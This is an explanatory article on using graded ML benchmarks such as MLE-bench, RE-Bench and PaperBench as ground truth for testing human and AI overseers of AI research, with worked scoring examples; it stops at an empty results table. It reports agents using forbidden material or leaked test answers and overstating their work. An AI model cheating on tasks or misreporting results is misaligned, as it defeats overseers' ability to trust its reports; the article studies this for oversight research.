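# Paper replication and machine-learning engineering tasks as graded stand-ins for open-ended research

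## Graded research tasks and why alignment experiments use them

A graded research task is a piece of machine-learning work that an AI system carries out by itself, usually over many hours, and that ends in a score. Three benchmarks of such tasks appeared in 2024 and 2025. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) adapts 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), AI systems replicate 20 recent machine-learning papers, writing the code from scratch. *RE-Bench*, published by the evaluation group METR in 2024, consists of seven research-engineering problems, most of them scored by a function.

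Besides comparing models, alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, can use these tasks to test methods for judging research done by AI. AI systems already do much of the labour of research. In the January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike of the AI company Anthropic wrote that its model Claude was producing almost all research code. Judging such work gets harder as the systems overtake the people checking them. To test a method for judging it, experimenters need work whose quality they already know, and tasks with a score supply that. Most research has no score, however, so a method that catches bad work on graded tasks may not catch it on the ungraded ones, where people need it.

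### One attempt at a task

One of the MLE-bench competitions comes from a research programme at four British universities. Its members wanted a fast way to predict the scalar coupling constant, which measures the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule. Quantum mechanics gives the number accurately, but the calculation takes days or weeks per molecule. Contestants in 2019 received the three-dimensional structures of many molecules, with the constants for some of them, and had to predict the rest. Imagine an AI system attempting this competition under the conditions that Chan and colleagues set. (The competition and the conditions are real, the attempt is invented.)

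The *agent* is a language model that acts in a loop. It writes code, reads the output, and writes more code until it stops or runs out of time. The model itself only produces text, so a program called the *scaffold* runs the code, returns the output as text, and prompts the model to continue. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect how the agent behaves. Chan and colleagues found that under two general-purpose scaffolds, agents tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, although they were instructed to use the full 24 hours to get the best score they could. A third scaffold, AIDE, designed for Kaggle competitions, keeps prompting for improvements until the 24 hours are up or the agent has produced a maximum number of candidate solutions.

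The *environment* is the task together with the machine, data, time limit and rules. Here the agent gets a folder with the competition's description and data, 36 virtual processors, 440 gigabytes of memory, one graphics processor and 24 hours. It must train a model and use it to make the predictions. It may not fill in answers from memory or look at other contestants' solutions. A tool checks whether a submission file is valid but does not reveal the score.

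The agent reads the description and writes a first script that computes the distances between atoms, trains a simple model on them and runs out of memory. It reads the error message, loads the data in pieces and tries again. To check its progress, it holds out part of the training data and measures the model's error on that part. Then it trains a separate model for each type of coupling, since the competition averages the error over types, and the error falls. Some hours later it writes a file with one number for each pair of atoms and runs the checking tool. The full record of every action and result is the *trajectory*.

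A *grader* turns an attempt into a score. For this competition, the grader is a program that holds the true constants, computes the error and looks up where the result would have ranked among the human contestants. In PaperBench, it is a language model that checks the attempt against a long list of requirements.

### Testing an overseer

The organisers split the data by molecule, so no molecule in the training data appears in the test. Suppose the agent mistakenly holds out random pairs of atoms to validate its model. Pairs from the same molecule then end up in both its training and validation sets, so the error looks much smaller than it will be on new molecules. The agent reports an excellent result for a model that gets a mediocre score from the grader.

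An *overseer* is a person, a model or a combination of both that must judge an agent's work. In an oversight experiment, the experimenters give an overseer the code and the agent's report, withhold the score, and ask whether the work is sound. Because they have the score, they can tell whether the overseer missed the faulty split. Their knowledge of whether the work is good is the *ground truth*. They repeat this test over many attempts, usually with and without some aid for the overseer, and count how often the verdicts match the ground truth.

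A hypothetical example shows why the last step is necessary. Of 100 attempts, 60 are sound and 40 are flawed. A reviewer working alone approves 70 of them, 50 sound and 20 flawed. With help from a second model that points out possible bugs, the same reviewer again approves 70, but now 60 are sound and 10 are flawed, so half as many flawed attempts get through. Experimenters without ground truth would see 70 approvals both times and conclude that the help made no difference. They might even prefer a worse assistant that persuaded reviewers to feel more confident. Adding a second reviewer would not solve this problem, because two people can easily miss the same subtle error and agree.

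*Scalable oversight* is the use of AI to help people evaluate AI. The hope is that checking work is easier than producing it. For example, a programmer who would never have found a bug can often confirm it once somebody points to the line. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other alignment researchers, Leike (2023) gave three requirements for testing such methods. The tasks should come from the real world, they should be too hard for people to judge directly, since otherwise the method adds nothing, and the experimenters need some ground truth. These requirements are hard to meet together because real tasks that people cannot judge rarely come with an answer, so experimenters need a workaround to get one.

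Leike, crediting a colleague, recommended planting flaws deliberately. Experimenters take a real answer from a model, make a copy with a subtle error in it, and show each evaluator one of the two at random, with or without assistance. Because they planted the error, they know where it is. Leike reported an early trial with written summaries, in which people found more flaws when they could read a model's critique of the summary. An audience member objected that evaluators might learn to spot the tampering instead of the error. Leike agreed and added that an assistant model might similarly recognise the sort of text that results when somebody asks a model to insert a flaw, which would make the assistance look more effective than it is.

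Another approach, *sandwiching*, uses experts' judgment as ground truth. It tests a model that knows more about a subject than one group of people but whose work a second group, the experts, can judge. The non-experts try to get good results from the model using some oversight method. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports a first experiment, with two sets of hard questions. Participants simply discussed the questions with a chatbot, a method the paper calls imperfect but surprisingly effective. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to software planning, with users who can neither fully specify what they want nor reliably check what they get. It measures the gap between a model's performance under non-expert supervision and its performance under expert supervision. Leike thought sandwiching useful but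 less general than planting flaws, since it requires experts the experimenters can trust.

Expert grading is also slow. Starace and colleagues had experts grade attempts at five papers by hand to test whether a language model could do the grading for PaperBench, and a single attempt took an expert tens of hours. The model they chose agreed with the human graders on 83% of the requirements on average, compared with 48% for random marking. This was a small oversight experiment, with a model as the overseer. A program that contains the true coupling constants does its part of the grading in seconds, as often as needed, which is much of the appeal of tasks with an automatic score.

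### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Some kinds of work are far easier to score than others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this difference using terms from Leike's 2024 essay *Crisp and fuzzy tasks*.

A *crisp task*, such as writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A *fuzzy task* lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it, as they do about what a research paper implies. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. People can recognize a bus in a picture at a glance, though hardly anyone could write down what makes it a picture of a bus. Bowkis and colleagues therefore distinguish *hard-to-supervise tasks*, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example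 from alignment research is deciding how much an experiment on a model organism (a model that researchers have deliberately given some bad trait) reveals about whether a different, more capable model is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers can't check the answer by putting the capable model in a position to do serious harm and watching what it does.

"Systematically" is the important word in that definition, because adding reviewers helps with independent, random mistakes but not with errors that all the reviewers share. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without good evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists abandoned the idea only after new experiments and a new theory. They doubt that alignment research can rely on the same kind of correction, because it might come only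 after somebody had deployed a dangerous model.

These are regions of a spectrum, and a single piece of work can span much of it. Bowkis and colleagues observe that automated red-teaming, in which one model tries to provoke another into bad behaviour, involves a series of judgment calls about which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to read the resulting trajectory, even though the task seems fairly crisp at first. Even the chemistry competition required some judgment. Nobody disputes the final error figure, but the agent had to decide how to test its own model, and it made that decision badly.

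Fuzzy tasks most need better oversight, but their ground truth is harder to obtain than that of crisp tasks. A LessWrong post from May 2026, *benchmarking real work*, argues that all existing evaluations of AI ability contain too few fuzzy tasks. For tests of oversight, Bowkis and colleagues suggest two compromises. One is to use tasks like those in sandwiching, which are easy for an expert to supervise and hard for everyone else. The other is to use research that people finished after the agent's training data ends, so that the experimenters know the results but the agent does not.

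Compromises of this sort may not preserve what makes the hard tasks hard. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that scalable oversight research at Anthropic focused on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 and made little progress. The best guess was that the labeled fuzzy tasks available to the researchers do not benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had nothing to improve. If that guess is right, the tasks with known answers were a poor sample of the tasks that mattered, and the experiments could not have shown whether the techniques work.

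### What the benchmarks were for

Researchers built the three benchmarks to measure how well AI can do AI research, not to test overseers. The large AI companies had raised the question of AI's research ability in their safety frameworks, which are published policies naming the dangerous abilities a company will look for in its models and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Two teams at OpenAI, Chan and colleagues and Starace and colleagues, offer their benchmarks as possible measures for three of these policies: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The title of the RE-Bench paper states a similar aim, to evaluate agents' AI research and development capabilities against human experts.

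The worry is that agents that can improve the code that trains them might advance AI faster than people can understand or prepare for the consequences. Both OpenAI teams also mention that the same agents could speed up safety research.

Researchers measuring capability report the score as their result, while those running an oversight experiment use it to check the judgments of an overseer who hasn't seen it. The accuracy of each individual grade therefore matters more in an oversight experiment. A capability score is an average over many attempts, so grading errors do little harm if they are too high about as often as they are too low. But an overseer judges one piece of work at a time, and if the grade for that piece is wrong, the experimenters will count a correct verdict as a mistake.

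The two purposes also call for different agents. Researchers measuring capability want the agent's best honest effort and discard the rest. Starace and colleagues found 10 cases in 646 runs in which an agent had used forbidden material, such as the original authors' code, and set those scores to zero. An experiment that tests overseers would keep all 10, because an overseer has to catch bad work that looks good. Such an experiment needs many good and many bad attempts, so a benchmark on which agents nearly always succeed or nearly always fail is of little use.

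MLE-bench also differs from real research. Chan and colleagues chose competitions with clear problem statements, clean data and a definite metric, and they acknowledge that real AI research often includes working out the data and the metric. They still believed that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. They may be right, but alignment researchers need to infer how well overseers would do on open-ended work. An agent's skill might carry over quite well while the person checking it does worse than before, because that person has no score to learn from and no agreed idea of what a good answer would look like.

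## Machine-learning engineering scored by a metric

In the simplest kind of graded research task, which includes MLE-bench and RE-Bench, the agent has to improve its score on a metric chosen in advance. It may use any method within the rules, and the grader scores only the result. The main difference between the two benchmarks is that agents can usually see their official score while they work on RE-Bench, but never on MLE-bench.

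### How MLE-bench produces a score

Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. They dropped those organised by Kaggle's community, which get less vetting, and reviewed the remaining 586 by hand. They kept a competition only if its description was complete enough to work from, its metric could run on a local machine, and its training and test data came from the same distribution. That left 75, plus seven for people developing agents. They estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The estimate was under two hours for 22 competitions, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15. The 22 shortest form Lite, a version of the benchmark that is cheaper to run.

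Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. Chan and colleagues therefore built new test sets for most competitions from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. The grader ranks the agent's score on the new test set among scores that people earned on the old one, which is fair only if the two sets are about equally hard. To check this, the team scored each competition's sample submission on both sets.

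Some of the rebuilt sets are nevertheless faulty. On the benchmark's project page, Chan and colleagues list a speech-recognition competition in which the same speakers can appear in both the training and the test data. Here the benchmark's builders made the same mistake as the imaginary agent did with its molecules. In the molecule competition, the test molecules are missing from one of the structure files. The team has postponed the repairs until a second version of the benchmark so that scores already on the leaderboard stay comparable.

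The 75 competitions use many different metrics, so the grader converts each result into a medal under Kaggle's own rules:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

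*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives the gold thresholds for several of the competitions. Gold goes to the top five in a competition with 50 teams, the top 13 with 1,688 teams, and the top 16 with 3,330. The same medal can stand for very different amounts of progress. In the 1,688-team competition, contestants predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. A submission that does nothing has an error of 1.096, a perfect one would have an error of 0, and 0.984 is enough for gold, so a gold medallist may have closed only a tenth of the gap. In the 3,330-team competition, where contestants tell icebergs from ships in radar images, gold requires closing 84% of the gap.

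The headline figure for an agent is the percentage of its attempts that earn a medal of any colour. Chan and colleagues meant this to be hard, and they found only nine people who had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. But a medal is all or nothing. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a more recent agent, relies mainly on percentile rank instead:

$$P = \frac{N-R}{N-1} \times 100$$

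Here N is the number of entries and R is the agent's rank, with 1 the best. Suppose an agent improves from 1,500th to 200th place among 1,688 teams. Its percentile rises from 11 to 88, but it still earns no medal because the cutoff for bronze is 168th place.

The choice between the two measures can change which agent looks better. *MLE-World* (2026) compared the plain AIDE scaffold with a method called Fusion. AIDE won gold with 11.8% of its submissions and Fusion with 5.9%, but Fusion produced valid submissions more often (96.1% against 78.4%) and its average percentile was 10.4 points higher. If experimenters studying oversight treat a medal as the ground truth for good work, they will count an overseer as wrong for approving a careful attempt that came 169th. Percentile or raw error would be a safer ground truth.

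### The results of 2024

Human contestants often spend weeks on a competition. The agents had 24 hours and unlimited use of the checking tool, which gives no score.

The best agent of 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, running in a scaffold (a surrounding program) called AIDE. It won medals in 16.9% of competitions and beat the median human contestant in 29.4%. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, won medals in 8.7% under AIDE, 4.4% under the general-purpose scaffold OpenHands and 0.8% under MLAB. Its medal rate was about ten times as high under AIDE as under MLAB.

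Many failures were mundane. Only 55% of GPT-4o's attempts under AIDE ended with a valid submission, partly because agents did not always run the checking tool, even though their prompts encouraged it. MLAB often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window. Agents also ran commands that exhausted the machine's memory, and they rarely considered how long their code would take. Adding graphics processors made no clear difference. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of competitions without one, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, though it never tried to use the second in the logs that Chan and colleagues read. A 100-hour time limit raised the rate somewhat, to 11.8%.

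These percentages don't correspond directly to levels of human skill. On average o1-preview won seven gold medals, more than the five a person needs to become a Kaggle Grandmaster. But some of the 75 competitions never gave out medals, and the agent often had newer techniques than the original contestants, some of whom competed more than ten years earlier.

### What repeated attempts presuppose

With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview's result rose from 16.9% to 34.1%. The measure behind the second figure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, the experimenters run the agent n times on each competition, count the c runs that win a medal, and compute

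$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{competitions}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that k runs picked at random from the n all fail. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability of at least one success, and the expectation averages this over competitions.

If 3 of 16 runs on a competition succeed, pass@1 is 1 − 13/16, or 18.75%. There are 120 ways to pick two of the 16 runs, and 78 of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 78/120, or 35%. Pass@8 is 90%.

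If o1-preview had had the same 16.9% chance of winning a medal in every competition, eight independent attempts would have won at least one medal in about 77% of them. The actual figure was 34.1%, so its successes were concentrated in some competitions, and in many others it would have failed however often it tried.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. In the example with 16 runs, 3 of the 120 possible pairs contain two successes and 39 contain exactly one. A judge who always recognises the better run of a pair gets a medal 35% of the time. A judge who picks at random gets one 18.75% of the time, the same as with a single attempt, so a second attempt helps only if the judge does better than chance. A judge who is right in 80% of the mixed pairs gets a medal 28.5% of the time.

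MLE-bench's grader judges solutions using the correct answers. An agent working alone has to choose among its solutions without them, and it can choose badly. During the 100-hour runs, Chan and colleagues graded, every hour, the solution AIDE then considered its best, and the number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a better solution with a worse one. In open-ended research, an overseer would have to choose. A pass@8 score measured with a perfect grader is therefore an upper limit on what people could get from eight attempts, and how close they come depends on the quality of their oversight.

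### Scores in late 2026

Agents have improved substantially since then. The best entry on the official leaderboard scored 31.6% in May 2025 and 59.6% in December. By February 2026, the date of the latest entries, two agents had reached 61.3%. Two others scored higher, at 62.7% and 77.8%, but both are marked because their developers reported that the agents had used leaked test answers.

In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report medals in 70.7% of competitions (53) within 24 hours, matching the best earlier result in their comparison, and in 76.0% (57) within 48 hours. Every submission was valid. They ran the benchmark only once at each time limit, so part of the difference between the two results may be luck. One reason for the single runs is that a pass through the benchmark at 24 hours per competition takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor.

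The rise from 17% to over 70% reflects a mix of better models, better scaffolds and better equipment, which results on the 22 Lite competitions help to separate. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, won medals in 68.2% of its attempts at these competitions with the model GPT-5.5. On the same competitions in 2024, GPT-4o won medals in 12.1% of attempts with the general-purpose OpenHands, and o1-preview in 35.9% with the specialised AIDE. A current model in a general coding tool therefore does much better than the best specialised agent of two years before. Specialised systems still have an edge, and the one introduced in the same paper scored 13.6 points higher than Codex.

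Chen and colleagues' system illustrates what a specialised scaffold adds. It keeps a written list of problems that seem to limit performance, with possible remedies for each and its confidence in each remedy. It tests one remedy at a time. If the validation score improves by a preset amount, the system keeps the change and raises its confidence in the remedy. Otherwise it restores the old code and lowers its confidence. In a controlled comparison on Lite with the same models, the system's first complete solution won a medal 57.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% for a plain loop of writing and testing code and 28.8% for an agent that also searched for relevant methods beforehand. The system's procedure resembles scientific work in its use of hypotheses and controlled experiments, but every hypothesis is about what will raise a given metric and is judged by that metric. In open-ended research,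 someone would first have to work out what result should count in favour of a hypothesis.

Judging by one system, agents have also become more consistent. The system described in *ScienceFlow* (2026) averaged 70.2% over three full runs of 75 competitions, winning medals in 158 of 225 attempts. It won at least one medal in 54 competitions and missed only four times in those, but it failed all three times in the other 21. Counting its best result in each competition would have raised its score by less than two points, to 72%.

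That helps users of the agent but makes it harder to test overseers, because an overseer who knew which competitions suited the agent could predict nearly all of these medals without reading the code. Such a test needs a mix of good and bad attempts, which experimenters could get by including weaker agents or shortening the time limit. They could also compare raw scores, which may differ considerably between two attempts that both won a medal.

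### RE-Bench and the same clock for people and agents

The people on a Kaggle leaderboard worked years ago, with other tools and no 24-hour limit. METR designed RE-Bench for a closer comparison, with human experts and agents attempting the same tasks under the same time limits. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly survey of the field, summarises the results. More than 60 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. One of the seven tasks is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Another is to run a scaling-law experiment, predicting from small training runs how larger ones would behave. A third is to train the old language model GPT-2 further so that it answers questions.

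RE-Bench's tasks need much more graphics memory than the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists 640 gigabytes for RE-Bench and 24 for MLE-bench.

The best agents of 2024, built on o1-preview and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. On some tasks the agents kept up with the experts at every time limit, and they wrote one kind of kernel faster than any of the experts.

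On RE-Bench, the time budget is the length of a run multiplied by the number of runs, and the score is that of the best run. The human attempts lasted eight hours, so a human score at 32 hours is the best of four separate attempts, not the result of one expert working for 32 hours. The agents' budgets could likewise consist of many short runs. RE-Bench scores therefore assume, as pass@k does, that someone can pick out the best attempt. This is reasonable on RE-Bench because a scoring function does it.

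The agents lead early because they write code much faster than people, who need time to understand a problem before they can produce results. Starace and colleagues saw the same pattern in paper replication, where o1 was ahead of human experts at first but behind them after 24 hours. o1 made most of its progress in the first hour. They concluded that it could write a lot of code quickly but could not work strategically for longer. The experts' scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because the experts were still digesting the paper.

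This accounts for the experts catching up within a single eight-hour attempt, but it can't fully explain why their lead grew between eight and 32 hours, since no expert's attempt lasted longer than eight. The gain beyond eight hours came from choosing among more attempts, which helps most when the attempts differ. Four experts may well try more varied approaches than four runs of one model, which may repeat the same idea. This explanation would fit the concentration of o1-preview's medals on MLE-bench, though neither result proves it.

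METR later included RE-Bench in a larger set of tasks for measuring time horizons, the length of task that agents can complete half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025) had to convert RE-Bench's continuous scores into passes and failures, so they counted an agent as passing if it reached the average score of the human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. They also note that agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback or where they had to seek out relevant information themselves.

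The eight-hour crossover is not a reliable description of current agents, which make much better use of long time limits. In the MLE-bench experiments of 2024, GPT-4o won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added to them slowly. ScienceFlow had medals in 35 competitions after four hours and in 54 by the end of its 24-hour runs. Chen and colleagues' agent was still improving on its second day. These results come from a different benchmark, with no human experts working under time limits, so they do not show where the crossover would fall today or whether there would be one. They do weaken the explanation that the crossover happens because agents plateau early.

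### What the agent knows about its score

On most RE-Bench tasks, the agent can run the scoring function while it works. It makes a change, checks the score, and keeps or drops the change. ResearchGym, by Garikaparthi and colleagues, also lets agents call the grader whenever they like as they try to improve on the methods in five recent papers. A visible score does not necessarily make a task easy. Their agent, which used GPT-5, beat the methods it was given in only 1 of 15 runs, and its progress levelled off after about nine hours.

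Kaggle falls between RE-Bench and MLE-bench in how much feedback it gives on scores. Human contestants can often submit up to five times a day and see a score on a public leaderboard, while a private leaderboard determines the final ranking. Chan and colleagues found that some submissions were overfitted to the public leaderboard, doing well there but worse on fresh data, so they based their medals on the private leaderboard.

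An agent on MLE-bench has to produce its own feedback. *AutoMLGen* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical method. The agent writes a program that trains a model, tests it on data held back from training and prints the result. The scaffold runs the program, reads the metric from the output and compares it with the metric of the version the program was developed from. An improvement earns a reward, a repaired bug earns a bonus, and a crash brings a penalty. The scaffold uses these rewards to decide which version the agent should develop next, so the whole search depends on a metric produced by the agent's own code.

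That number can mislead if the agent splits the data badly, as in the molecule example, or chooses among too many candidates. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on a different set of 400 examples. Chance alone moves each measurement by about two percentage points, and the luckiest model will appear to be about 85% accurate. (In practice the candidates usually share one validation set, so their errors are related and the effect is smaller.) On MLE-bench this luck does not carry over into the official score, because the grader uses separate data. If the function that guides the agent also produces its final score, some of the luck stays in the result.

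To guard against misleading feedback, Chen and colleagues keep the answers to the validation data in a separate service that returns only a score, so the agent that writes the code cannot see the answers or grade itself.

Developers can also use scores that are meant to stay hidden. In the experiments on Lite reported in *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), the official grades were visible between rounds of development and influenced later rounds. The paper notes that its result is therefore not an estimate of pass@1 for a fixed agent. Chen and colleagues' comparison excludes submissions that used feedback from the test set, following the official leaderboard's practice.

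Hiding the score from the agent makes a task more useful for testing overseers. An agent that can see its score will discard most of the work that would score poorly, and an overseer with access to the scoring function can rerun it. Without that feedback, an agent sometimes submits poor work and sincerely reports that it is good, which is the kind of error that overseers of open-ended research have to catch. MLE-bench produces such errors and provides a score to check the reports against, although the agent still knows which metric it should be estimating.

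## Paper replication scored by a rubric

An agent replicating a paper has to use the paper's method, whereas on MLE-bench and RE-Bench it may use any method that raises its score. No single metric captures how well a replication has gone, because a machine-learning paper usually makes several claims and supports them with many experiments, and the agent may get only some of these to work. PaperBench therefore divides each paper into small requirements, often hundreds, and grades each one separately.

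### Running the authors' code or writing new code

*Reproduction* means getting a paper's results again by running the authors' code, while *replication* means getting them with code written from scratch, though many researchers use the words more loosely. According to the essay *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, reproduction is a much more limited task, since replicating a study can mean repeating experiments on human subjects.

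The essay announced *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a reproduction benchmark with three tasks for each of 90 papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. In the easiest task, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to answer questions about it, such as what a model's accuracy was at a certain point in training. In the hardest, it gets the code, the data and a readme file, and must install the software and work out how to run the code. The researchers ran each paper's code three times and accept answers within the range predicted from those runs.

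The best agent of 2024 completed 21% of the tasks on *CORE-Bench Hard*, a leaderboard at Princeton University. Its maintainers declared the benchmark solved in December 2025, after Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, scored 78%, or 95.5% after people corrected grading errors by hand. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then searched the agents' logs and found 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer already in one of the supplied files. On their corrected version, the top agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%.

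However, reproduction in general is not solved. Siegel and colleagues took their papers from CodeOcean, a website that stores runnable code with its data and software, and kept only those whose code they could rerun in under 45 minutes. They saw no need to include papers that fail to reproduce, because CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can run the code, not whether the paper is right. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this choice for favouring work already known to be reproducible. In a 2022 challenge that Siegel and colleagues analysed, volunteers fully reproduced only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data.

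*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a less tidy set of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, grouped by what their authors had released. For each paper, the agent had to reproduce one preselected result, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a standard set of images, within a tolerance. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models. Where the agent had to train the model itself, the best rate was 27%, and where it also had to write the code, 15%. The four models tested are not among the strongest available, so these rates probably understate what current agents can do. The groups also contain different papers, so the differences between rates may not be due only to what was released. Still, every agent did worst when it had to work without the original code, as agents must for every paper in PaperBench.

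### One attempt at a paper

Starace and colleagues chose their 20 papers from those that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected for special presentation in 2024. One of them, *What Will My Model Forget?*, compares methods for predicting which examples a language model may start to get wrong when developers train it further to fix a mistake.

An agent attempting this paper receives the text and an addendum in which the authors clarify details and mark some parts as out of scope. In the original experiments, it had a machine with one GPU, up to 12 hours, and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models. It may search the web, but it may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. It doesn't see the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper what to replicate.

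The agent submits its code with a script that runs all the experiments. A program copies the submission to a fresh machine and runs the script there. Only files generated by this rerun count as results, so numbers left over from the agent's own session get no credit. The rerun alone would not detect a script that just prints the paper's numbers. The scripts in the original experiments ran for 5.5 minutes on average, although the limit was 12 hours, so few of them can have run anything close to a full set of experiments.

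A judge then marks the submission against the rubric, which is a tree of requirements. At the top is the replication of the whole paper, below it are the main contributions, and below those are ever smaller parts. The smallest requirements are the *leaves*, each of which an expert who knows the paper could check in under 15 minutes. The judge passes or fails each leaf, and there are three types:

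- A code leaf asks whether the source code appears to implement something correctly. For the paper on forgetting, one of these concerns code that generates a model's predictions on a particular dataset and compares them with the right answers.
- An execution leaf asks whether the rerun carried something out, for example whether it evaluated a simplified prediction method on every model and dataset and recorded the scores.
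- A result leaf asks whether the outcome agrees with the paper. One example is the finding that removing a certain term from the prediction method lowers its average score in every setup. Small numerical differences are acceptable if the trend is right.

A rubric with only result leaves would be enough in principle, because replication means matching the results. But nearly every attempt in 2025 would have scored close to zero on it, and the benchmark could not have measured partial progress. A rubric with only code leaves would also be enough in principle, because correct code produces the right results when run, but Starace and colleagues point out that nobody can fully determine whether code is correct without running it.

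### How the marks add up

The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves between them, from 69 for the shortest to 1,963 for the longest. Of these, 3,674 concern code, 4,076 execution and only 566 results. The leaves do not count equally, however. Every node in the tree has a weight that expresses its importance compared with its siblings, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

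$$S_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $S_i$ is the score of child $i$, which is 0 or 1 for a leaf, and $w_i$ is its weight. The calculation runs from the leaves up to the root, whose score is the paper's *replication score*. The benchmark's headline figure is the average replication score over all 20 papers, so a paper with a long rubric counts the same as one with a short rubric.

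Suppose a paper makes two contributions, the first with weight 3 and the second with weight 1. The first has a code leaf and an execution leaf, each of weight 1, and a result leaf of weight 2. An agent writes the code correctly and the experiment runs, but the outcome disagrees with the paper. The first contribution therefore scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4, or 50%. The agent never starts on the second contribution, which scores 0. The whole attempt scores (3 × 50% + 1 × 0%)/4 = 37.5%, even though it matched none of the paper's results.

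Another agent might skip the first contribution and fully replicate the second, including its results, for a score of 25%. Someone who wanted to know whether any of the paper's findings hold up would learn more from this attempt than from the one that scored 37.5%. The other attempt scores higher because it made progress on the more important contribution, which has more weight in the rubric. This weighting makes sense for measuring an agent's ability, but the total score is a poor measure of how far people can trust the results. Experimenters studying oversight would do better to look at the result leaves separately.

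### A language model as the judge

Because marking by hand is slow, the judge in the original experiments was a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. It grades one leaf at a time. It reads the paper, the addendum and the requirement, then ranks the submission's files by relevance. If the files don't all fit in its context window, it reads only the top ten. It then writes down what a correct solution should contain, compares the files with that description, and gives the leaf a 0 or a 1.

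Starace and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with experts on *JudgeEval*, their set of hand-marked attempts, using *F1*. This score combines precision (the share of leaves passed by the judge that deserved to pass) with recall (the share of deserving leaves that the judge passed). The o3-mini judge scored 0.83 and cost about $66 a submission, while they estimated that an expert would cost $1,200, for 12 hours' work at $100 an hour. The larger model o1 scored only slightly higher, at 0.84, and cost $830 a submission.

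Errors in single marks can cancel out in a rubric's total, as they do in an average over many attempts. Suppose a rubric has 300 leaves of equal weight and the judge marks 17% of them, or 51 leaves, wrongly. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too generous or too strict, the total is typically off by two or three percentage points. If two thirds of the errors are too generous, the total is nearly six points too high. In either case, the mark for a single requirement is wrong about one time in six.

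The judge is also least reliable on code. Its F1 was 0.94 on result leaves and 0.82 on execution leaves, but only 0.72 on code leaves. This is a problem for PaperBench Code-Dev, a version of the benchmark that skips the rerun and marks only the code leaves. Code-Dev needs no GPU for running experiments and cuts the cost of grading to about $10 a paper. But o1's scores on Code-Dev had a correlation of only 0.48 with its scores on the full benchmark, so they accounted for less than a quarter of the variance in the full scores. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy preliminary indication.

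Salunkhe and colleagues' judge has a similar F1 of 0.82, but it decides whether the run as a whole reproduced the chosen result, so a mistake is not averaged out over hundreds of leaves. However, this judge can also recompute metrics from saved outputs, which it is instructed to do where the evidence is unclear. It is also instructed to treat the agent's report as a set of unverified claims and trace every number to the run that produced it.

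### The results of 2025

Starace and colleagues tested their agents in two scaffolds. BasicAgent lets the model work until it decides it has finished. IterativeAgent removes the option of stopping early and repeatedly prompts the model to take the next small step. The table gives the overall scores and the average scores on each type of leaf, in percent.

| | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
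|---|---|---|---|---|
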